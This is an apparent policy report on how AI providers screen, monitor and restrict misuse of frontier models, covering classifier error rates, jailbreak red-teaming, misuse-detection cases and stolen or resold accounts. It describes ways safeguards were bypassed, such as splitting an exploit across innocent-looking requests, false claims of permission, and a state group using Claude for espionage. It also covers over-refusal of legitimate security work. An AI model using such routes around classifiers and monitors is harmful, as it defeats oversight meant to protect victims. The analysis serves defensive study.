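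Anthropic replies that everyday security work, such as searching source code for vulnerabilities, doesn't need special access. An independent researcher who passes the identity check can also use the stronger model to confirm flaws and analyse malware. This is a good reply for researchers who only report flaws, but a weaker one for those whose clients or reward programmes want to see a working exploit before they pay.

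Foreign researchers can't be sure of getting access, and they can do little about it. The US government helps review every organisation that applies for Anthropic's top tier. When the government lifted its export-control order on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access to a set of US organisations. Some of the accreditations that Anthropic accepts are national, such as CHECK in the United Kingdom and FedRAMP in the United States, but it also accepts credit for discovering a vulnerability, which anyone in the world can earn. Anthropic had planned to include organisations from more than fifteen countries in Project Glasswing by June, and it is working with the US government to make more foreign organisations eligible.

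Providers have a security reason to treat some countries differently, because some governments can order even an honest researcher to share a login. But refusing everyone in such a country also leaves its hospitals and software maintainers less protected, and many of the programs those maintainers look after are used worldwide.

Researchers use pseudonyms because companies sometimes threaten to sue people who report flaws, and some governments punish them. Giving an AI developer a copy of a passport creates a record that a court could demand or a thief could steal, even though it does not make the researcher's name public. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

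Approved users also give up privacy in their work. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's scheme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters. A penetration tester's conversation with a model may contain a full description of how to break into a client's network. If the provider keeps such conversations for 30 days, an attacker who breaches the provider could find hundreds of them in one place.

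Anthropic's plan to let customers store this data themselves would help protect customers' privacy. So would homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer analyse data without decrypting it and has been suggested by advocates of differential access. But a person still has to read some conversations to decide whether an alarm is justified. Competition may lead providers to monitor less, since customers prefer the provider that watches them least.

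A developer could reduce several of these problems by letting another organisation vouch for applicants. A company that runs reward programmes for bug hunters often knows their real names already, because it pays them. It could confirm to the developer that the person behind a pseudonym is real and has reported bugs responsibly for six years, without revealing their name. It could also refuse to vouch for that person again if the developer banned them. The developer would have to trust the company's checks, and investigators would need a court order or the company's help to learn who the person was. But the developer could use the hunter's record as evidence and would not have to protect their passport details.

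## How well classifiers separate harmful from legitimate requests

Most people who use a frontier model never apply for special access, so the provider has to judge their requests by content. Classifiers make most of these judgments, and their mistakes affect both sides of the rule, because missing harmful requests lowers r and blocking harmless ones raises f.

### How a provider screens a request

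Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage screening system. A small program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and flags those that seem to concern cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines only the flagged exchanges, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the exchange. Running a second language model on every message would be slow and expensive, which is presumably why the probe runs first.

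A classifier typically produces a score, and the provider chooses the score at which the system intervenes. The system can then refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model. Fable 5.1 usually passes it on, with Opus 4.8 answering flagged cyber requests and Opus 5 answering flagged biology requests. Honest users still get an answer this way, while attackers get only the help the weaker model gives everyone. The classifiers intervened so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that the company rates Fable 5.1 as almost identical to Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

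Training a classifier starts with written rules about what to allow and block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote these rules after consulting experts, produced new training examples from them, and retrained the classifier. For cybersecurity, the company collected examples of prohibited exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and added attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because these do the most to enable widespread abuse.

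### Why the text rarely reveals intent

Penetration testers imitate criminals, so the two groups often send the same requests. Anthropic accepts that only context separates these requests, namely who is doing the work and whether they have permission. Criminals can falsely claim to have permission, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims it can't check somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. This is a good reason to use a separate classifier, since a user who persuades the main model still has to get past it.

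In biology, beneficial work can require dangerous materials. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked every request about growing pathogens or isolating toxins would obstruct both kinds of work. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers exploit this overlap by disguising dangerous work as ordinary research.

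Anthropic sorts cyber requests mainly by what someone could do with the answer. After Fable 5 returned in July, the company published four categories of cyber requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended response from Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block |
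| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to a break-in | Allow, though some blocks will happen by mistake |

Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software during an authorised test. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders.

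The boundary between the two middle categories is hard to apply to searches for flaws. A search is high-risk if other models couldn't have found the same flaw, but nobody knows which flaw a search will find until it finishes. Fable 5.1's rule avoids this problem because a classifier can detect before the search starts whether the user has supplied source code or a compiled program.

### The safety margin

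Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. If the classifier slightly underestimates the danger of a harmful request, the request usually still falls within the margin and the system blocks it. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model.

The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. A minor jailbreak gets the user only into the margin, where the answers are unlikely to be dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets past the margin and unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor.

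A provider can reduce false positives by narrowing the margin, but it will then miss more harmful requests. It can avoid this trade-off by training a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones, which Anthropic says it did in its biology update. The company checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but that wording doesn't specify how often it fails to. An update can also make false positives more common. After the jailbreak report that led to the June export-control order, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

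### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier will flag mostly innocent people if malicious users are rare enough. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 security-related sessions, of which 1,000 are malicious (these numbers are hypothetical). If the classifier catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 990 malicious sessions and 49,950 legitimate ones.

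| | Malicious sessions | Legitimate sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 49,950 | 50,940 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 949,050 | 949,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 50,940 flags are correct, or about 2%. If the provider cuts the false-positive rate from 5% to 2%, the classifier still raises 19,980 false alarms, and fewer than 5% of its flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

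A second classifier could remove most of the false flags if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it examined only the 50,940 flagged sessions and had the same error rates, it would confirm about 980 of the malicious ones and about 2,500 of the legitimate ones, so 28% of the final flags would be correct. But in practice, when one classifier mistakes a penetration test for an attack, the other often will too.

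A classifier can be worth using even if 98% of its flags are wrong. Suppose a false alarm costs a legitimate user $20 in lost time, and each malicious session has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a $20 million incident. Stopping a malicious session then prevents $2,000 of harm on average. For each one it stops, the classifier also flags about 50 legitimate sessions, which costs users about $1,000. But the same error rate would make its flags a bad basis for closing accounts. If each session came from a different person, a provider that banned everyone it flagged would ban about 50 legitimate users for each malicious one.

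The width of the safety margin is a separate decision. Suppose a wide margin catches 99% of malicious sessions with a 5% false-positive rate, while a narrower one catches 95% with a 2% rate. The wider margin stops 40 more malicious sessions but causes 29,970 more false alarms, or about 750 for each additional session stopped. At $20 per false alarm, stopping each of those sessions costs about $15,000 and prevents only $2,000 of harm, so the narrower margin is better. If the average incident cost ten times as much, stopping each session would prevent $20,000 of harm, and the wider margin would be better. A provider therefore has reason to accept more false alarms in biology than in most security work.

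Attackers can also retry, which is a reason to choose the wider margin. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average to get past a classifier that catches 95% of them, and 100 to get past one that catches 99%. The extra failures give the provider more chances to notice a pattern in the account's requests.

### What the published figures count

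When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it reported that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure differs from the 5% in the example because it covers sessions on every subject, most of which presumably have nothing to do with security or biology, and it includes correct blocks as well as mistakes. If 2% of all sessions involved security work, the classifiers could activate in every one of them and the overall figure could still be below 5%.

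Anthropic's later figures are all reductions from an earlier level.

| Announcement | Reported change | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 biology update, August 2026 | About 85% fewer | Times the system passed a biology-related request to a weaker model, whether rightly or wrongly |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 85% fewer | Flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, compared with Fable 5 at launch |
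| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | About 60% fewer | Cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | About 55% fewer overall, and 40% fewer in biology | Blocks in early testing on three Anthropic products, compared with Fable 5.1 |

The percentage reduction alone doesn't show how many mistakes remain. An 85% cut would leave 12% of harmless elementary biology questions flagged if Fable 5 flagged 80% of them at launch, but only 3% if it flagged 20%. These improvements also do little for professional biologists, because Anthropic still intends to pass research in areas such as virology and molecular design to its Opus models.

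The 60% reduction for Fable 5.1 reflects both better accuracy and a change of policy. Anthropic at one point calls it a reduction in false positives, but also explains that part of it came from letting users search for vulnerabilities. If Fable 5 blocked such a search because the old rules prohibited it, the classifier was working as intended, so permitting the search reduces interventions without making the classifier more accurate.

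The November figures reported by Pogorelec include another 60% cut in cyber blocks. That figure covers Anthropic's chat service and its Cowork product as well as Claude Code, while the September figure covers only Claude Code. People may ask quite different questions in the other two products, so multiplying the two cuts doesn't establish that only 16% of the original blocks remain.

Another way to estimate the burden on users is to test the same model on the same tasks with stricter and looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test for AI agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with stricter safeguards and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% with looser ones. The two have identical weights, so the difference of about five percentage points comes from the safeguards and chance variation. On scientific research tasks, the difference between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 was only 0.7 points. The burden therefore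 depends heavily on the type of work, and an average over all users will understate it for people doing the most affected types.

### Error rates that are still missing

To judge a classifier, an outsider needs to know what share of harmful requests it misses and what share of legitimate requests it blocks, with both rates measured on the same kind of request. One rate isn't enough, because a provider could bring either to zero by blocking every request or none.

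Anthropic has published such a pair of rates for a monitoring tool that runs after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each response to ask Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the tool flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those labeled high priority. At rates of 78% and 1%, the million sessions in the example would produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so about 7% of the flags would be correct.

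This test measures agreement with another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both failed to flag would not count as a miss. The tool is still useful, and it adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and its assessment takes only a few extra words. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the tool has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

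Anthropic also publishes both error rates for Fable 5.1's own refusals, tested without the classifiers. With the standard instructions from Anthropic's chat service, the model gave harmless responses to 99.5% of harmful requests and refused 0.3% of harmless ones. Without those instructions, the figures were 94.7% and 0%. The instructions, which are a few paragraphs long, therefore prevented most of the harmful responses while causing very few refusals of harmless requests. But the test requests were all clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and classifiers make most of their mistakes on ambiguous ones.

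Anthropic tested its live cyber classifiers on samples of real traffic. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. An AI model decided which sessions were purely defensive, so the results depend on how accurately it labelled them. In a separate test of harmful requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at the top of the scale, so the test was too easy to show how often they miss harder cases.

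None of these figures measures what share of real flags is correct or what share of real attacks gets through. The provider could estimate the share of correct flags by having experts review a few hundred flags. The share of missed attacks is much harder to estimate, because a missed request leaves no flag to review. In the example, only 10 of the 949,060 unflagged sessions are malicious, so reviewers picking sessions at random would have to read about 95,000 to find one.

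Outside researchers can't test these classifiers on their own. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, a study of AI systems that detect misuse, reports that its researchers had no access to the leading companies' monitoring systems, and recommends testing those systems separately from the models they protect. A provider could allow this without publishing private conversations, for example by letting an outside group run a secret set of harmful and harmless requests through the classifier and publish both error rates.

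### How well the safeguards resist jailbreaks

No safeguard fully resists jailbreaks, and Anthropic thinks a fully resistant safeguard is probably impossible. The company instead tries to make jailbreaks require so much time and so many resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking its safeguards. They spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging but doesn't show that none exists. Even if testers of that skill found one every 1,000 hours on average, they would have a 37% chance of finding none in that time. A few hundred hobbyists could put in as many hours by each spending an evening on the problem.

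According to Anthropic, the UK's AISI did better than the reward hunters, making progress towards a universal jailbreak for long tasks during a brief initial test. Anthropic also says that AISI's US counterpart, CAISI, which tested the safeguards before and after the June update, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". These findings are compatible, since a safeguard can be stronger than any before it and still fail against government experts.

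Anthropic also hired outside firms to attack Fable 5.1. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in four sessions, its testers got a working exploit by combining the model's answers to innocent-looking requests with help from a weaker model.

Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable 5.1, in which case Fable 5.1 gave the testers no uplift. Researchers could check this by giving the weaker model the same tasks on its own. Even if Anthropic is right, the result shows the limits of judging conversations separately. Each request to Fable 5.1 may have been acceptable on its own, with the harmful purpose apparent only to someone who could see the requests together.

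Two other firms had less success. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. The firms worked under contract and Anthropic reported their results, so these tests are less independent than AISI's.

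*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a larger study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals. The June version, which covered the two models available then, found that both resisted most attacks but that the remaining weakness was larger than the overall averages suggested. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every kind of request is well protected, or that one kind is unprotected and an attacker who wants that kind of help can get it.

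The study also shows how much a jailbreak rate depends on the definition of success. In June, an attack counted as successful if at least two of three AI judges agreed that it had worked. The later version required at least four of five. A stricter threshold will remove some false successes but may also remove real ones, so a lower rate after such a change doesn't necessarily mean the models have improved.

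Comparing providers is harder still. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT‑5.5, and had only made progress towards one for Fable 5 by the time Anthropic launched it. This suggests that Fable 5 was harder to break, but OpenAI changed its safeguards after the test, and AISI may have spent a different amount of effort on each model. One of Anthropic's partners rated Fable 5's cyber safeguards the most robust of any model it tested. The partner tried 30 published jailbreak techniques, and none got Fable 5 to comply with a harmful request made in a single message. The only other models Anthropic names from that comparison are its own Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

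In a fair comparison, the same testers would spend the same number of hours on the same tasks with each provider's model. The comparison would also measure how much legitimate work each provider blocks, since a company can make its model look robust by refusing nearly every request about security.

### Grading a jailbreak

Companies and governments have no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks matter. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale based on four criteria.

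| Criterion | What it measures | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task the technique works on | A technique that works on many of them |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | A technique that works on the first or second try |
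| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public |

Adding the four scores gives a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if a narrow technique reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated level 0, however broad or easy it is.

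Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

By the same reasoning, the bypass behind the June order would probably have scored at or near zero, since weaker models could reproduce what it revealed. A shared scale would have given Anthropic and the government a common basis for discussing how urgent the bypass was. But the scale has the same weakness as other arguments about marginal risk, since a jailbreak may score low only because rival models can be jailbroken too.

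The scale also depends on measuring the gain correctly. A reviewer has to know what the best available alternatives can do, and these change every few weeks. Testing a jailbreak against several other models would take time that a provider may not have if attackers are already using it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic plans to start applying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

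### Complaints from security professionals

Security professionals began complaining about blocked work before Fable 5 existed. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April about new settings for Git hooks, which run scripts automatically when programmers save or share code. Anthropic's system blocked the question as prohibited cyber content. Helton applied for verification and received approval within days. The approval excluded ransomware, but Opus 4.7 wrote some when Helton asked.

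The safeguards therefore blocked a harmless question and then allowed a prohibited one. This is only one person's experience, and it predates the stricter classifiers on Fable, but it shows that a system with many false positives can still miss obvious misuse, so users' frustration is not evidence that the safeguards work.

The complaints became more common after Fable 5's release in June. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system had passed routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic classifies incident response as benign, so these were false positives if the tasks were as routine as Lee described. His experience is consistent with a block rate below 5%, because that average includes millions of people who never ask about security.

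Other researchers objected that even simple code analysis set off the filters, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. The article describes the filters as based on keywords. Anthropic's account of its probes and classifiers suggests they are more sophisticated than that, but a trained classifier can still learn to associate certain words with danger and flag harmless requests that contain them, as a keyword filter would.

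Anthropic doesn't dispute that it blocks too much. It replied that it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. It also argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal. OpenAI has made a similar admission about GPT-6 Astra.

The argument about delay is persuasive for the great majority of users, who rarely ask about the blocked subjects, but less so for security teams. Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex, so a team investigating a large break-in may lose access to Fable 5 for the kind of work where it would help most. Verification lets some of these people avoid the blocks, but someone whose work only occasionally touches on security may not think it worth applying and will keep running into them.

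## How well providers detect malicious accounts

A provider can find misuse in weeks of an account's activity that no single request reveals. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake profiles on its dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and nobody could have spotted the deception from a single conversation. But over two weeks, the fake profiles produced about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people.

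Providers look for suspicious patterns across an account's history and between accounts. They close the account if the evidence is strong, and can ask for proof of identity if it is weaker. Anthropic asks for proof when it suspects someone is reselling Claude or using it from a country where the company doesn't offer it, and it bans users who fail the check.

### Counting flags over time

Repeated flags are much better evidence that an account is malicious than a single flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 are malicious, and that each user has 20 sessions a month. A classifier flags half of the malicious users' sessions and 2% of everyone else's. If the provider investigated every account with at least one flag in a month, it would investigate about a third of its innocent users. If it waited for five flags, it would still catch 99% of the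 malicious users and would investigate only about 40 innocent ones.

The five-flag rule works only if an innocent user's flags are unrelated to each other, which isn't true for penetration testers. Suppose that 1% of innocent users are security professionals and that the classifier flags 40% of their sessions. The rule then selects about 9,500 professionals, and fewer than one in ten of the accounts it selects are malicious. A provider needs evidence about who is behind an account to tell attackers from these professionals.

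### What gives an account away

Sign-up details can connect an account to something its owner has done elsewhere. OpenAI (2025) banned a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with that of known hacking groups. Someone had reportedly used the email address behind at least one of these accounts to send phishing messages. Payment details can also help, since a stolen card suggests fraud whatever the user asks the model. In one case Anthropic investigated, the account had a randomly generated email address and shared internet connections with fake accounts the company had already banned.

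Location helps providers detect malicious accounts mainly because they don't offer their models in some countries. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, for example. People can disguise where they are connecting from, but they often reveal it in other ways. The people behind three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location but then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their role was.

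OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people who posed as Americans on social media but wrote their instructions to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese. Language is weak evidence on its own, because many Americans write in Chinese, but these operators had also uploaded a work report that set out their strategy for influencing public opinion.

Accounts that behave in the same distinctive way probably belong to the same person. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, with software that always requested 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic has since built detectors for the operation's patterns of use, in case the same person opens new accounts. Linking accounts also helps when most of a group's accounts look innocent. A Russian team writing software for attack drones had nine accounts,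 but used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

A long sequence of requests can reveal a purpose that is not clear from any one of them. A procurement manager in Moscow asked Claude for supplier lists, tender documents and letters requesting price quotes, which any buyer might need. The manager also had Claude write briefings for a director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) uses the term "gray zone" for ambiguous activity such as translating text, modifying code and creating a website.

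Some of the strongest evidence comes from outside the provider. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that Russian-speaking malware developers posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. It also notes that technical details in a case on Korean-language malware matched a report by the security company Trellix. A provider working alone would miss such clues, however good its classifiers were.

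### Why detection needs stored data

A provider that deletes each conversation immediately can still run a classifier on it first. But it can't compare this week's requests with last week's, look for the same behaviour in other accounts, or check a tip about something that happened a few days ago. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so the company has to store data for a meaningful period.

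Providers can also search stored data to answer questions that arise later. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions in countries it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, but a few had notable dual-use potential.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its Mythos and Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as of November the company kept prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then deleted them automatically, unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them. When it introduced the rule, Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. It also expected the data to help it reduce false positives.

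The retention rule covers only the most capable models, so customers who qualify for zero retention can still have it on the others. Nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover. One group in the report ran a platform giving biologists in blocked countries access to Claude, and used a zero-retention service to hide the biologists' questions.

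Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model whose provider kept their data. Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after the June launch, as reported in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI had already announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts and answers.

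Anthropic's new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a company keep the stored data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons or the use of a stolen login. It sends any alarm straight to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversation.

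Letting customers review alarms about their own use should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if a thief has its login or an employee is misusing the model, and its staff can tell an authorised test from an attack much more easily than Anthropic can. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker would be reviewing alarms about itself. The large banks and companies that helped design the system are unlikely to be attackers, but this risk is a good reason not to offer the same terms to an unknown firm. Related activity at two customers may also be harder to connect when each holds its own records.

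The system was due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible organisations use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications. The live classifiers still check this traffic, but if someone steals one of these organisations' logins, Anthropic has no stored conversations to search.

### What the published cases show

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. The attackers, whom the company identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group, told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They gave it small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, at times carrying out several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

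The attackers' sustained activity led Anthropic to detect them in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful, including major technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic didn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went undetected.

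The malicious users needed no evidence for their cover story, because they only had to tell it to the model. A verification programme would have required a business registration and a client reference, though a state intelligence service could probably have supplied both.

An organisation's staff may not know who controls it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to run through an invented person. Its local employees did genuine research and apparently did not know whom they were working for. If a provider had interviewed them, their honest answers would have misled it.

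*Operation "ScopeCreep"* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to improve Windows malware hidden in a tool for video games. The developer used each account for a single conversation, so no account built up a suspicious record. OpenAI still found the accounts through its large-scale search for cyber abuse, which suggests that a provider can sometimes connect accounts with very little history.

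The table compares these cases with others from the two companies' reports.

| Case | Who the user appeared to be | What exposed the user | Time taken | Harm before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 (Anthropic) | Staff of security firms, testing defences | Sustained activity | Start date not disclosed; ten days to map the operation | A handful of about 30 targets breached |
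| Malware in a gaming tool, 2025 (OpenAI) | A series of new users | A large-scale search for cyber abuse | Not disclosed | Malware probably in circulation, with no sign of wide spread |
| Comments about US data centres, 2026 (OpenAI) | Americans from various backgrounds | Not disclosed; language and uploaded reports pointed to China | Not disclosed | Posts on X that drew little or no engagement |
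| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic, 2026 (Anthropic) | A local journalist | A tip from outside investigators | Not disclosed | Daily broadcasts that local news outlets also carried |
| Attacks on European political groups, 2026 (Anthropic) | The owners of stolen logins | Not disclosed | The campaign ran for a month | At least 14 of 42 targets breached |
| Plans for an anti-torpedo system, 2026 (Anthropic) | A supplier to the US defence industry | An internal investigation into weapons work | Not disclosed | A technical proposal of more than 200 pages |

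Providers describe in great detail what malicious users did, but they seldom say how long it went on before the users were caught. That makes the monitoring hard to judge, because finding an account after a day is much more useful than finding it after three months.

Providers detected most of the propaganda campaigns early enough to limit them, since these need weeks or months to build an audience, but they often detected hacking too late to help the victims. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours. At another victim, they used a stolen login token to gain full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. Finding such an account the next day can protect the criminals' later targets, but only a classifier that screened requests live could have protected that victim.

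### Fake accounts used to copy models

*ChatGPT under attack?* (The News International, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had linked more than 15,000 accounts to one campaign to copy the model behind ChatGPT. Google published a threat tracker on such campaigns earlier that year.

Anthropic attributes campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. It counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026, the most it has measured. The campaigns differed in the average number of exchanges per account, calculated from the published totals.

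| Company named by Anthropic | Fake accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 in 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | About 6 |

An account that sends 860 requests a day stands out, though some honest businesses send more. An ordinary user might send six a day. A limit on each account's volume would therefore have done little to stop Moonshot's accounts, unless a few of them sent most of the requests. To catch that kind of campaign, a provider has to discover that thousands of low-volume accounts are connected. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

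Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's attributions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it names. It has detailed evidence about its own traffic, but it could correctly detect copying and still misidentify who ordered it, because the same networks of fake accounts often serve several customers. For example, some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Even perfect detection of fake accounts wouldn't completely stop copying. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people may have been ordinary users who reached Claude through an app that secretly kept their conversations.

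### Stolen and resold accounts

A thief who logs in as a real customer benefits from that customer's good reputation. Thieves usually target companies' API keys. Anthropic points out that a criminal can sell a stolen key or use the model for free, and can also hide behind the key's owner, because the activity appears to come from them.

One hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The stolen data included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The ShinyHunters criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic.

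Anthropic requires approved security users to replace their keys every seven days. This rule would have cut those three weeks to one at most, unless the criminals could steal the new key too. Misuse of a stolen key is harder to detect because the owner's normal activity continues alongside the thief's. The clearest sign is a change in behaviour, such as a shop's customer service software starting to scan foreign networks. A provider can notice that change only if it knows what the shop normally does.

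Resold accounts pose the opposite problem, because many people may use one account. The account with the randomly generated email address served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, one of them used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifier allowed it because the proposal was about weakening a virus. Anthropic knew only the reseller, though knowing the applicant and the laboratory might have helped it judge the risk.

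Customers of these resellers also take risks. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group claimed to sell discounted access to Claude but secretly connected buyers to a different model. It also stole the buyers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers. An account used in an attack could therefore be registered to someone who was looking for cheap access.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

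The most embarrassing failure involved the model that Anthropic had restricted most tightly. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview. They had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.)

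Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic's Mythos model with the credentials of a forum member who worked for one of the company's contractors. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access presumably still worked when its reporters checked. The group had used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

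Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no indication the activity had spread beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. The statement doesn't show whether Anthropic had noticed anything before the reporters contacted it.

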